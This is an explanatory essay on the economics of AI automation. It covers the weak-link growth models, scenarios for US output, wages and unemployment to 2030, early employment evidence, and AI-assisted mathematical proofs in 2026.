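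An elasticity of 0.5 makes the arithmetic easy. Suppose ten people in a workshop make chairs, one chair at a time. Each person does one stage, which takes ten minutes, so a chair takes 100 minutes. If a machine does nine of the stages instantly, a chair takes ten minutes and the workshop makes ten times as many. If the nine people whose stages were automated then help with the tenth, that stage takes one minute, and the workshop makes 100 times as many chairs as it did at first.

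In general, when tasks that account for a share s of total costs become free, output is multiplied by 1/(1−s) if the freed workers do nothing, and by 1/(1−s)² if they all move to the remaining tasks. At another elasticity σ, the multiplier with idle workers is 1/(1−s) raised to the power σ/(1−σ), and moving the workers multiplies output by a further 1/(1−s).

| Share of tasks that becomes free | Output, elasticity 0.5, freed workers idle | Output, elasticity 0.5, freed workers move | Output, elasticity 0.3, freed workers move |
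|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.04 times | 1.03 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 720 times |

Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy. If AI wrote unlimited software for free, the country would be only 2 to 4 percent richer, which largely explains why 100 million times as many transistors did so little for the economy. Most of the gain from automation comes when nearly all work is automated. Raising the automated share from 90 to 99 percent covers less than a tenth of all work, but it multiplies output by another factor of 10, or of 100 if workers can move to the tasks that remain.

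Jones and Tonetti use the formula to estimate the effect of AI doing all cognitive work at no cost. They count cognitive work as a third of the economy, and at an elasticity of 0.3 output rises by only 18 percent. But that calculation assumes that every former office worker stays idle. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain would be nearly 80 percent. The actual gain would be somewhere in between, since an accountant can learn to look after the elderly sooner than to wire a house, and the accountant's office can't be used for either job. The small gains that economists often quote for automating cognitive work depend heavily on the assumption that displaced workers stay idle.

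They depend even more on the elasticity. Economists have not measured it for tasks, so Jones and Tonetti infer it from studies of how easily capital replaces labour in general, which give estimates of 0.3 to 0.7. They treat these as upper limits, because firms can also replace labour by automating new tasks, which makes substitution look easier than it is. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a higher range, 0.45 to 0.87. Jones and Tonetti's best evidence for a low value is firms' spending on computers. If computing power could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their income on it as it became cheaper. That share rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though the amount of computing has grown enormously.

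The table gives levels of output, and the growth rate depends on how long the economy takes to reach them. A hundredfold increase over ten years means growth of nearly 60 percent a year, but over a century it means less than 5 percent. "Free" is also an exaggeration. As Erdil and Besiroglu point out, if AI never adds more than nine times the present human effort to any task, output can't rise more than tenfold, even if every task is automated. Trammell and Korinek estimate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could have run about 10 million virtual researchers, assuming software as efficient as the brain. That is far fewer than the roughly 165 million people in the American labour force, though the supply of chips had been doubling every ten months.

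### How much automation has already done

To apply the model to the past, Jones and Tonetti needed to know which tasks machines had taken over and when. No statistical office records this, so they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool search the literature. For each industry, the tool listed essential tasks that people could do in principle and had done by 1950, then estimated decade by decade how far machines had taken over each one. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. On average, machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

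In the model, automating a task adds nothing to growth at first, because a firm switches as soon as the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving while the worker mostly does not. A graduate today, for example, is probably not much better at inverting a matrix by hand than one from 1950. Jones and Tonetti find that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at their respective tasks. Machines accounted for 35 percent of business income, so this difference added about 1.3 points (35 percent of 3.6) to annual growth in total factor productivity. Everything else together contributed roughly −0.1, which gives the actual growth rate of 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023.

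They then imagined that firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while the machines already in use kept improving at their actual rate. In that scenario, at least 87 percent of the later growth in total factor productivity disappears. By 2023 the machines would have been extremely good at their third of the tasks, but those tasks would have become so cheap that improving them further would do little for the economy. Growth came from continually automating more tasks. On this account, automation has driven American growth since 1950 without making it any faster, and a new wave of automation could do the same.

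The 87 percent figure is much less certain than it looks, because it depends on the assumed elasticity. It falls to 57 percent if the elasticity is 0.1 and rises above 100 percent if it is 0.5, which means that productivity would have fallen without new automation. The figure also depends on the assumption that firms automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. Inventors are unlikely to have improved machines as quickly if they could never put them to new uses, so the experiment is more a way to divide up the credit for past growth than an estimate of what would have happened.

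The ChatGPT estimates are the biggest weakness in the results, and Jones and Tonetti called them the key "weak link" in their January draft. If tasks passed to machines only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the machines' lead over people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the method can no longer show that automation contributed much. Human experts should repeat the count before anyone relies on the figure.

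### Two simulations

Jones and Tonetti also used the model to simulate the future economy. In the simulation, part of output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. This is the explosion argument with weak links added. They ran the simulation with two different speeds of improvement.

If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be with no acceleration. If AI instead makes machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry did between 1987 and 2017, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In the equations, income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060. That is impossible in a real economy, so the date marks when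 machines have taken over the last human tasks and the equations stop being useful.

The faster simulation starts with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the historical rate, so it assumes a break with the past has already happened. Growth still takes decades to explode. Jones and Tonetti take this as evidence that weak links slow growth even in an extreme case.

Jones and Tonetti also simulated different long-run outcomes. If some tasks always need a person, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which they set at 0.5 percent a year. If no tasks do, growth explodes. Their examples of tasks that people will likely still do for decades include calming a dementia patient through a bad night and running a kindergarten classroom. In the slower simulation, growth is almost identical for the next 75 years whichever outcome follows. Economic statistics from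 the next few decades might therefore be of very little use in predicting which one will occur.

Growth eventually explodes if the feedback from output to ideas is strong enough. Jones and Tonetti measure this feedback with an index of increasing returns, Φ (phi), which must be above 1 for an explosion. Φ is roughly the yearly improvement in people's work plus 1.43 times the automation rate, all divided by the growth rate of total output. For American business, these rates are 0.5, 1.7 and 3 percent respectively, so Φ is just under 1. Replacing the 1.7 percent with the computer industry's automation rate of about 4 percent raises Φ to about 2.

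American business is thus just below the line. By this formula, an automation rate of 1.75 percent instead of 1.7 would reach it, and ChatGPT's count can't be trusted to within 0.05 percentage points. In the January draft the index was above 1, and growth reached at least 5 percent within 75 years in every scenario. By March the long-run forecast had dropped by half. The nearer-term forecasts changed much less, because growth this close to the line accelerates very slowly on either side of it. The forecast gain in income by 2060 was 19 percent in January and 13 percent in March.

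### Which objections change the result

Dominic Coey answered the January draft in a blog post, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026). Coey accepts the work as a way of measuring past automation, but thinks a growth economist would have recognised everything it says about AI ten years ago. Coey proposes several changes and concedes that they are much easier to suggest than to build into a working model.

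One concerns where inventors direct their effort. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task, in a fixed pattern. In reality, an invention would earn the most at the tasks that limit production, so inventors should aim at those. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) supports this with a model in which machines improve as they collect data. In that model, when tasks are hard to substitute for each other, investment goes disproportionately to the tasks with little data, and automation keeps spreading.

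But inventors could make money from bottlenecks in 1950 too. The historical automation rate of about 2 percent a year already includes whatever they achieved by targeting them, and growth stayed level. The objection changes the forecast only if AI makes it much easier to break a bottleneck once someone has found it. That could happen, since an AI model trained for one purpose is often useful for others, whereas inventing the combine harvester did not help anyone automate kindergartens. It would be a reason to expect faster automation, which the economic model can already represent.

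Coey's doubts that the model's parameters are fixed matter more in the long run. Jones and Tonetti assume that ideas get harder to find at the rate economists have measured in the past. AI might slow this by searching old research and combining its results, or by choosing better experiments. American business is so close to the threshold for explosive growth that a modest change would be enough to make growth eventually explode instead of settling at a steady rate. Changing the parameter for how strongly past discoveries hold back new ones from −2 to −1 raises Φ from 0.95 to about 1.4. However, in the computer-industry case, Φ is 2 and growth still takes about 40 years to explode. Making research this much easier would therefore lead to explosive growth eventually, but would not by itself do so within the next decade or two.

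Coey also suggests that AI could make people better at the tasks that remain for them. A nurse with a good diagnostic assistant might improve by more than 0.5 percent a year. If everyone improved by one extra percentage point a year, growth would rise by about 0.6 points, in line with labour's share of income. That would be a large gain by the standards of the last 150 years, but it would not make growth explode.

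Digital workers could change the result completely. Coey would add them to the model as a third input, alongside machines and people, that firms can increase by investing. The effect depends on which tasks digital workers could do. If they only did what software already does, nothing would change, because machines in the model already replace people perfectly at any task the machines can do, and firms can already build more of them. If digital workers could do almost every task that still needs a person, automation would finish within years instead of running at 2 percent a year for generations, and output would again equal A times capital.

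Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes the same point against a later version of the paper, which uses an elasticity of 0.2. A low elasticity holds down growth because people do the scarce tasks and people improve slowly. If robots do those tasks, the elasticity no longer matters much. The blogger expects robots as capable as a typical worker around 2030 and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, and attributes nearly all the disagreement with Jones and Tonetti to when such robots will arrive. The reasoning about growth is sound, but the date is a guess that extends rapid progress on mental tasks to physical ones. Robots also take time to build. The blogger thinks ordinary hardware engineering is now the main constraint on them, and expects other limits, such as energy, to hold back growth after 2030.

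Cognitive automation alone would probably not make growth explode, because people would still have to do at least half of the economy's tasks. If machines could do the other half without limit, and every displaced worker moved to the remaining tasks, output would rise about fourfold, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. Spread over 20 years, that is an extra 7 percent a year, which would be the fastest growth in American history but far below 30 percent. Sustaining 30 percent growth would require machines that can also do physical work, or discoveries that quickly make such machines possible.

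Explosive growth may not require full automation. Trammell and Korinek describe a model in which tasks become automatable faster than firms can build the machines to do them. People then still do some jobs that a machine could do, so an extra machine is worth exactly as much as an extra worker, and growth can take off while people still do some of the work. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on how AI affects research and innovation, also cites a recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough.

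Jones and Tonetti use a fixed list of tasks, which mostly leaves out new kinds of work. Trammell and Korinek point out that new work would not keep people essential if machines matched every human ability. They add that if such machines are possible at any price, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying, even without a sudden breakthrough in AI. Some work might stay with people because customers insist on a person, as they may with childcare, sport or religious services. If so, those services could eventually account for most spending, and measured growth could be slow even if machines made everything else at almost no cost.

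The automation rate is probably the best early sign of which side is right. By Jones and Tonetti's count, it has fallen slightly since 2000 across American business, though it has risen in software. Their industry figures end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from current AI. If the rate for the whole economy doubled to 4 percent, the computer industry's rate, and stayed there, it would support the case that AI is different long before growth approached 30 percent. Jones expects the largest benefits to take decades either way, but warns that the dangers could arrive sooner because an attacker needs to break only one weak link.

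## Three scenarios for 2030: output, jobs and wages

Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation hardly departs from normal growth in the next 75 years, so it is little help in forecasting the next four. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) look only as far as 2030. They built a model that estimates American output, pay and unemployment from assumptions about AI, and ran it on three sets of assumptions, which they call modest, substantial and extreme change.

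Anthropic published the paper in September 2026 through its Anthropic Institute. Charles Jones, one of the five authors, has been a paid Anthropic employee since 30 June, on leave from Stanford, according to the author's note in his *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), the Chinese translation of a journal article. Another author, Peter McCrory, also works for Anthropic. The company has reasons to talk up AI's effects to investors and to play down job losses to everyone else, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess. The paper gives no probabilities for the scenarios, but it shows the arithmetic that leads from the assumptions to the results, which anyone can check.

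### Five assumptions about AI

The model divides all work into tasks and weights each task by what employers pay for it. In the model, AI can affect only the tasks of cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 percent of American workers, and not those of builders, drivers, cooks or anyone else. This split is coarse. It counts nurses as cognitive workers, while the plain-language version, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, suggests nursing as a job that displaced call-centre staff could move into.

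Five numbers describe AI in each scenario. For a task such as reviewing contracts, the first four represent whether AI can help at all, how often lawyers use it, how much more they get done when they do, and whether AI reviews the contract outright or assists a lawyer. The fifth is how much new work for people appears as AI takes over old work.

| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
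|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain each time | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work that it does outright | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of human tasks and that people used it about one time in ten on those tasks, so it took part in 1.4 percent of all work. In the three scenarios, this share rises to 4, 12 and 30 percent by the start of 2030. The 1.4 percent figure may be too low, because it is based on how people use Claude and gives assistance only half weight. Workers in the St. Louis Fed's survey reported that AI helped in 6.3 percent of their hours.

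In the extreme scenario, machines take over 27 percent of human work (90 percent of 30 percent) in under four years. That is about 8 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, roughly five times the rate that Jones and Tonetti estimate for American business since 1950. The comparison is rough because the two measures of a task differ, but it shows that the scenario's inputs already assume a large break with the past.

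Multiplying the first three assumptions gives the approximate gain in productivity. In the substantial scenario, AI affects 0.30 of human tasks, people use it for 0.40 of those, and each use raises productivity by 57 percent, or 0.45 on the logarithmic scale economists use. The product is 0.054. Workers' pay makes up about 60 percent of national income, so total factor productivity rises by 0.6 × 0.054, or about 3 percent. The calculation is the same whether AI replaces people or assists them, though that greatly affects who gets the money.

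GDP rises by more than 3 percent because AI also makes machines and data centres more profitable, so firms build more of them.

### Who gets the extra output

| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
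| Wages in other jobs, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Even in the substantial scenario, growth would exceed the 4.7 percent of 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom, and the labour share would fall almost as much in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980.

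In the extreme scenario, the country is a third richer, but workers as a group get almost none of the gain. Suppose GDP without AI would have been $100, with $60 going to workers. In the extreme scenario, GDP is $132 but the labour share falls to 45 percent, so workers still get about $60. The owners of capital get $73 instead of $40.

Pay also shifts between workers. Of that $60, cognitive workers lose about $12, nearly a third of what they would have earned, because they have fewer jobs and each job pays less. Other workers gain about as much, because people such as builders and cooks become scarce relative to what AI produces. A transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, would make up the cognitive workers' loss and still leave the rest of the economy more than 20 percent ahead. Korinek and colleagues note that no government has made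 transfers on that scale in response to new technology.

The average wage depends heavily on how fast firms can add capital. In the main version of the model, the stock of capital grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the return on capital. If it grew by only 1 percent, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 9 percent lower than without AI. If firms could add unlimited capital without changing the return, the average wage would be 30 percent higher than without AI. Korinek and colleagues lean towards the view that capital is easy to add, because firms can build data centres in a year or two and borrow worldwide to fund them. Shortages of chips or electricity would therefore hurt workers as well as slow growth, because machines would still take over tasks but would be scarce and expensive.

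The unemployment figures depend as much on guesses about how quickly employers adjust wages as on guesses about AI. If cognitive wages adjusted at once, they would fall 42 percent below their path without AI, and only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages adjusted very slowly, 24 percent would be unemployed, while those who kept their jobs would earn slightly more than without AI. The published figure of 17.9 percent assumes that half of the gap between current and fully adjusted wages closes each year.

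AI that replaces people without saving much money can harm workers a lot while raising output only a little. Korinek and colleagues combine the substantial scenario's gains with a 90 percent rate of replacement, no new tasks, slow investment and displaced workers who struggle to change occupation. GDP ends up 7.2 percent higher, but total pay falls, and compensating the cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the gain.

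In August 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult put the model's questions to 10,980 American adults. The typical respondent expected AI to handle six of eight listed tasks as well as a professional by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40 percent of what it could do. When the responses are fed into the model, the median result is growth of 5.3 percent a year, almost exactly the rate in the substantial scenario. Most respondents have probably never thought about growth rates and might be surprised by what their answers imply.

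### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is robots. Korinek and colleagues assume no rapid progress in robotics, and give this as their main reason for stopping at 2030. The 34 percent pay rise outside cognitive work depends on that assumption. If robots could also lay bricks and cook, builders and cooks would not be scarce, and displaced office workers would have no other kind of job to look for.

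Research has little effect in the model. AI speeds it up only because research gets a fixed share of a larger GDP, and by 2030 the stock of ideas in the extreme scenario is 0.6 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. New ideas don't improve AI, so the model cannot produce an explosion of the kind Davidson describes. Anyone who thinks AI will soon improve itself has to enter a larger gain per task by hand. At least two economists who read a draft thought the model might underestimate how much AI could accelerate technical progress.

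The model also leaves out catastrophes, financial crises, recessions, new government policies and the further layoffs caused when people who lose their jobs cut their spending. In the model, displaced workers earn the full wage of a new occupation as soon as they find work in it. In the past, displaced workers have typically lost 10 to 20 percent of their pay, with the losses concentrated among those who changed occupation. The human cost in the extreme scenario would therefore be greater than the table shows.

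Robots and faster research could push growth above 15 percent, and crises and weak demand could push it below 2.4 percent. According to Anthropic, some reviewers thought the extreme scenario should be read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one already understated what was visible in the data. Some also questioned whether occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all.

### Why earlier machines did not end work

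History supports that last doubt. Machines have been taking over tasks for two centuries and most adults still have jobs, partly because people buy more of what becomes cheap. Suppose AI makes translators 57 percent more productive and the price of a translation falls to match. With the model's elasticity of substitution of 0.5, customers buy about 25 percent more translations, so the trade needs 80 translators for every 100 it needed before. If customers bought 60 percent more, it would need slightly over 100. In the first case, customers also spend a fifth less on translation, and what they buy with the savings provides work for someone else.

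The price of light shows how far prices can fall. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle cites an estimate that a person in the mid-nineteenth century had to work three hours to pay for an hour of comfortable reading light. By the late twentieth century it took less than half a second. The whalers, candle makers and children who lit gas lamps had to find other work, and they or their successors did.

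The other reason is that new tasks appear. Few nurses still write paper charts, for example, but some now monitor patients remotely, which none did thirty years ago. The scenarios use estimates by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo of how fast such work appears. Between 1947 and 1987, new tasks for American workers appeared roughly as fast as old ones were automated. Between 1987 and 2017, they appeared at about half the rate of automation. People were still working in 2017, but they received a smaller share of national income than in 1987, as the theory predicts when automation outpaces the creation of new tasks.

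Neither mechanism guarantees work for people if AI can do the new tasks too. When customers buy 25 percent more translations, the extra work goes to the cheapest translator, which might be the AI. Earlier machines replaced muscle or a few narrow mental skills, and Jones argues that this made human intelligence more valuable. A displaced clerk could learn work that no machine could do, and machines usually took decades to catch up.

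The outcome then depends on whether AI can learn a new task sooner than a person can retrain for it. People have some advantage at the start, because a new job has no recorded examples for AI to learn from. But if a nurse needs a year to qualify for a new role and AI masters it within months, few hospitals will pay for the training. Some new tasks may also be temporary. Anthropic's example of new work for nurses is checking how well an AI sorts incoming patients by urgency, and the need for that will shrink if the AI becomes reliable.

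In the extreme scenario, there are no new cognitive tasks, but wages outside cognitive work still rise because people keep all the physical jobs. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo considers what would happen in the long run if AI could do all economically valuable work. The economy would automate every task that could hold back growth, and might leave some inessential work to people. Wages would settle at the value of the computing power needed to replace a worker. If an employer could rent that much computing power for $20 an hour, a worker could not earn $30 for the same work. Pay would not have to fall below today's level, but output would keep growing with the supply of computing power while the number of workers did not, so workers' share of income would dwindle.

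The historical record is therefore good evidence that AI that does some tasks will leave plenty of others for people, but it is weak evidence about the effects of AI that can learn any task. It would be useful to measure how long people keep the new jobs that AI creates. If AI takes over most of those jobs within a year or two, new jobs will no longer be protecting workers as they did in the twentieth century, whatever the unemployment rate is at the time.

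### Whether growth could reach double digits

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's abilities are exploding but think growth above 10 percent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Benjamin Moll is one of the economists who commented on the draft of the scenarios. Alex Imas is director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, according to the interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any mental work people can. Moll and Imas both write in a personal capacity.

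Moll and Imas suggest starting with how rich the country will be in 15 years and then working out the growth rate. Doubling income in that time, which most people would call spectacular, requires only 4.7 percent growth a year. At the normal 2 percent, income would rise by about a third. At 16.6 percent, people would be ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. They consider 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline, which is close to the substantial scenario.

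This is a good antidote to loose talk about growth rates, but it only shows that double-digit growth would be astonishing. Present-day incomes would have astonished anyone in 1700. The argument has to rest on the five conditions that Moll and Imas think must all hold for growth to reach double digits:

1. Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI produces, and not on goods that still need human work or scarce materials.
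3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

The slow reorganisation of factories around electric motors is a reason to doubt the first condition, at least where AI takes over only parts of jobs. Coyle's article for the Bennett School of Public Policy mainly concerns the second. She argues that growth comes from meeting human needs, and that a need stops adding to growth once technology has met it. Printing replaced perhaps 50,000 hand-copied manuscripts a year with millions of books within half a century, and electricity made possible most of what people now own. Yet printing is 0.5 percent of British GDP and electricity generation about 2 percent. As cognitive work becomes cheap, Coyle expects AI's share of GDP to shrink in the same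 way, and spending to move towards trust, human relationships and things made by hand.

Coyle is right that cheap things end up as a small part of the economy, which is the weak-link argument applied to what customers buy. But printing and electricity lost their share of spending to things that people still had to make. If AI and robots could make those too, spending could shift to any of them without slowing growth. The second condition therefore depends on how much customers would pay to deal with a person once a machine was as good and far cheaper. People already pay extra for live music and handmade furniture, but few spend most of their income on such things.

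The third condition is an old worry. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, a post on Imas's blog, quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argued that an economy of mass production must decline once machines take most jobs, because workers are also the customers. In the extreme scenario, workers' total pay is about the same as it would have been without AI, so together they can buy about as much as they would have without AI. Others must buy the extra $32 of output per $100, and the owners of capital have an extra $33 of income. The economy need not decline if they spend that income or build data centres with it. Hoarding it in a panic would cause a slump, which none of the scenarios includes.

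The fifth condition may not be necessary. In the extreme scenario, growth passes 15 percent even though research in general hardly speeds up, because automation is very fast and investment follows it. However, Anthropic says the scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, so research on AI, at least, would have to accelerate. Requiring several conditions to hold together lowers the probability considerably. If each of the five had a 70 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be about 17 percent. But AI good enough to automate research would also speed up automation elsewhere, so the conditions are not independent, and the combination is more likely than multiplication suggests.

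Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and Andrew Ho stand to lose $240,000 if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American GDP per person after inflation is at least 15 percent above its highest level of a year or more earlier. Comparing with the earlier peak keeps a rebound from a recession from counting. Otherwise they win $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. At these odds, the bet makes sense for Moll and Ho if they put the chance of such growth below 20 percent, and for their opponents if they put it above. An economy on the extreme path would just about meet the condition early in 2030. Several years of growth at 12 percent would refute Moll and Imas's essay, but Moll would still win the bet.

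### Employment so far

Korinek and colleagues describe the effects on the labour market as relatively muted. The employment figures up to 2026 are consistent with all three scenarios, because nearly all the difference between them comes after 2027.

Young people in exposed occupations are the most likely exception. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found no widespread displacement, but employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than that of their peers. The gap is large but relative, so it does not mean that AI has eliminated 19 percent of those jobs. Some of it could come from hiring elsewhere.

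*Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) reports that since late 2022 French firms have cut permanent hiring of young people more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but that the total number of employees has not discernibly fallen. Both can be true because a firm that expects AI to do junior work can stop recruiting juniors long before it dismisses anyone. If AI replaces people this way, unemployment among experienced staff will be one of the last figures to rise.

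Statistics Canada, however, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Young Canadians were getting fewer jobs, but this was also true in occupations with little exposure to AI, where AI is unlikely to be the cause. In any study that does not compare occupations, a generally weak market for young workers could look like an effect of AI. The French and Stanford studies do compare them, so they are harder to dismiss, though exposed occupations may also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI.

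All this fits a technology that has begun to reduce entry-level hiring in some occupations but has not yet replaced workers on a large scale. Unemployment among cognitive workers, which was about 2.9 percent in mid-2026, would be a better guide to what happens next. A rise to 4.5 percent by 2030 would match the substantial scenario.

Most forecasters expect AI to take much longer to outperform people in every occupation. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports median dates of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming it happens this century. The extreme scenario requires AI to affect only about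 80 percent of cognitive tasks, and not necessarily in every occupation, so it could happen decades before the panel's milestone. The panel also answered before the mathematical results of autumn 2026, which led some prominent observers to move their own dates earlier.

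## Mathematics in 2026: AI as the inventor

Earlier tools helped people make discoveries without supplying the ideas. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, a Dutch draper, saw single-celled creatures through a microscope in the 1670s. Almost two hundred years passed before Louis Pasteur and Robert Koch showed that some of these creatures cause disease. Microscopes had improved, but someone still had to suspect the connection and think of experiments to test it.

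Computers took over calculation. In the early 1960s the mathematicians Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer decided to count the solutions to a great many equations, and they used a Cambridge computer to do the counting. They noticed a pattern in the counts themselves and turned it into a conjecture, a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved.

The closest precedent for 2026 is the proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois began their 1976 proof by showing that every map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. A computer then took about 1,200 hours to check that none of these arrangements could occur in the smallest map needing a fifth colour, so no such map can exist. Some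 mathematicians disliked a proof that nobody could check by hand. Appel and Haken chose the problem and devised the strategy, and the computer only checked the cases they gave it.

### Hundreds of results from single prompts

In May 2026 an OpenAI language model settled a question Paul Erdős had posed about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, counts this as the first time a language model had solved even a fairly well-known problem. In July Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about polynomials. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Problems, each with a million-dollar prize.

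Then, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. The company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, and the model solved or made substantial progress on 372 of them, about one in eleven. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63 percent of the 372 are full solutions and another 27 percent settle special cases. They put the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs, which is normal for research at this level. Soon after the release, mathematicians set up a forum, MathHelm (2026), to discuss such papers.

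Almost all the results came from a single AI agent working from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Appel and Haken had to give their computer a complete strategy, but the method Anderson describes in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (2026) requires almost no mathematics from the user. The user finds an open problem that a respected mathematician has written down, pastes it into a chatbot with a few words of encouragement, and waits an hour or two. The method failed about ten times in eleven for OpenAI, so it suits someone who wants many results better than someone who needs a particular one.

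### Who did what in the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula gives about 78,628, which is 130 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which for a million is 1,000. Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859 in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. He suggested that every point where this function equals zero lies on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

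In August 2026 an Anthropic employee asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed but made progress on a related question. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 percent of the zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised that lower bound to 67.2 percent.

Alpöge announced a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. It also covers a more general hypothesis about primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes at length from Alpöge's account of who did which part.

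The argument builds on work by the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov, who proved a version of the hypothesis for number systems with only finitely many numbers. Stepanov put an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation by building a polynomial that equals zero many times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts ten times, there can be at most ten solutions. This method is hard to apply to ordinary whole numbers because they have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero.

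Alpöge steered the work towards combining two quite different ideas that already appeared together in a toy version of the problem, and he identified the real setting that resembled the toy version. Claude then suggested replacing the repeated zeros with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that carry a function from one group of symmetries to another, each imitating one repetition. Handling primes up to a size X would take about √X lifts, or 1,000 for primes up to a million. Alpöge wrote that near the end "Claude far outpaced me". *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, the chain of lifts, and admits that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

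Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have done this alone, because an exceptional mathematician guided it throughout. The failure in August supports this. But Alpöge's timeline of the advances behind the proof begins only on 6 October, with one of OpenAI's results, so Claude had less to build on in August. Only an unguided attempt in November would show how much the guidance mattered. Even with this guidance, the division of labour was very different from Appel and Haken's in 1976. They understood their whole strategy and left the routine work to the machine, whereas Alpöge chose a direction and Claude supplied ideas that he is still trying to understand.

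Mathematicians might soon have found a proof without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on a separate one and has a draft of more than 900 pages, though he says it is far from ready.

### How a computer checks a proof

Alpöge drafted a prose version with Claude that ran past 250,000 pages. He released 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, instead of an ordinary paper.

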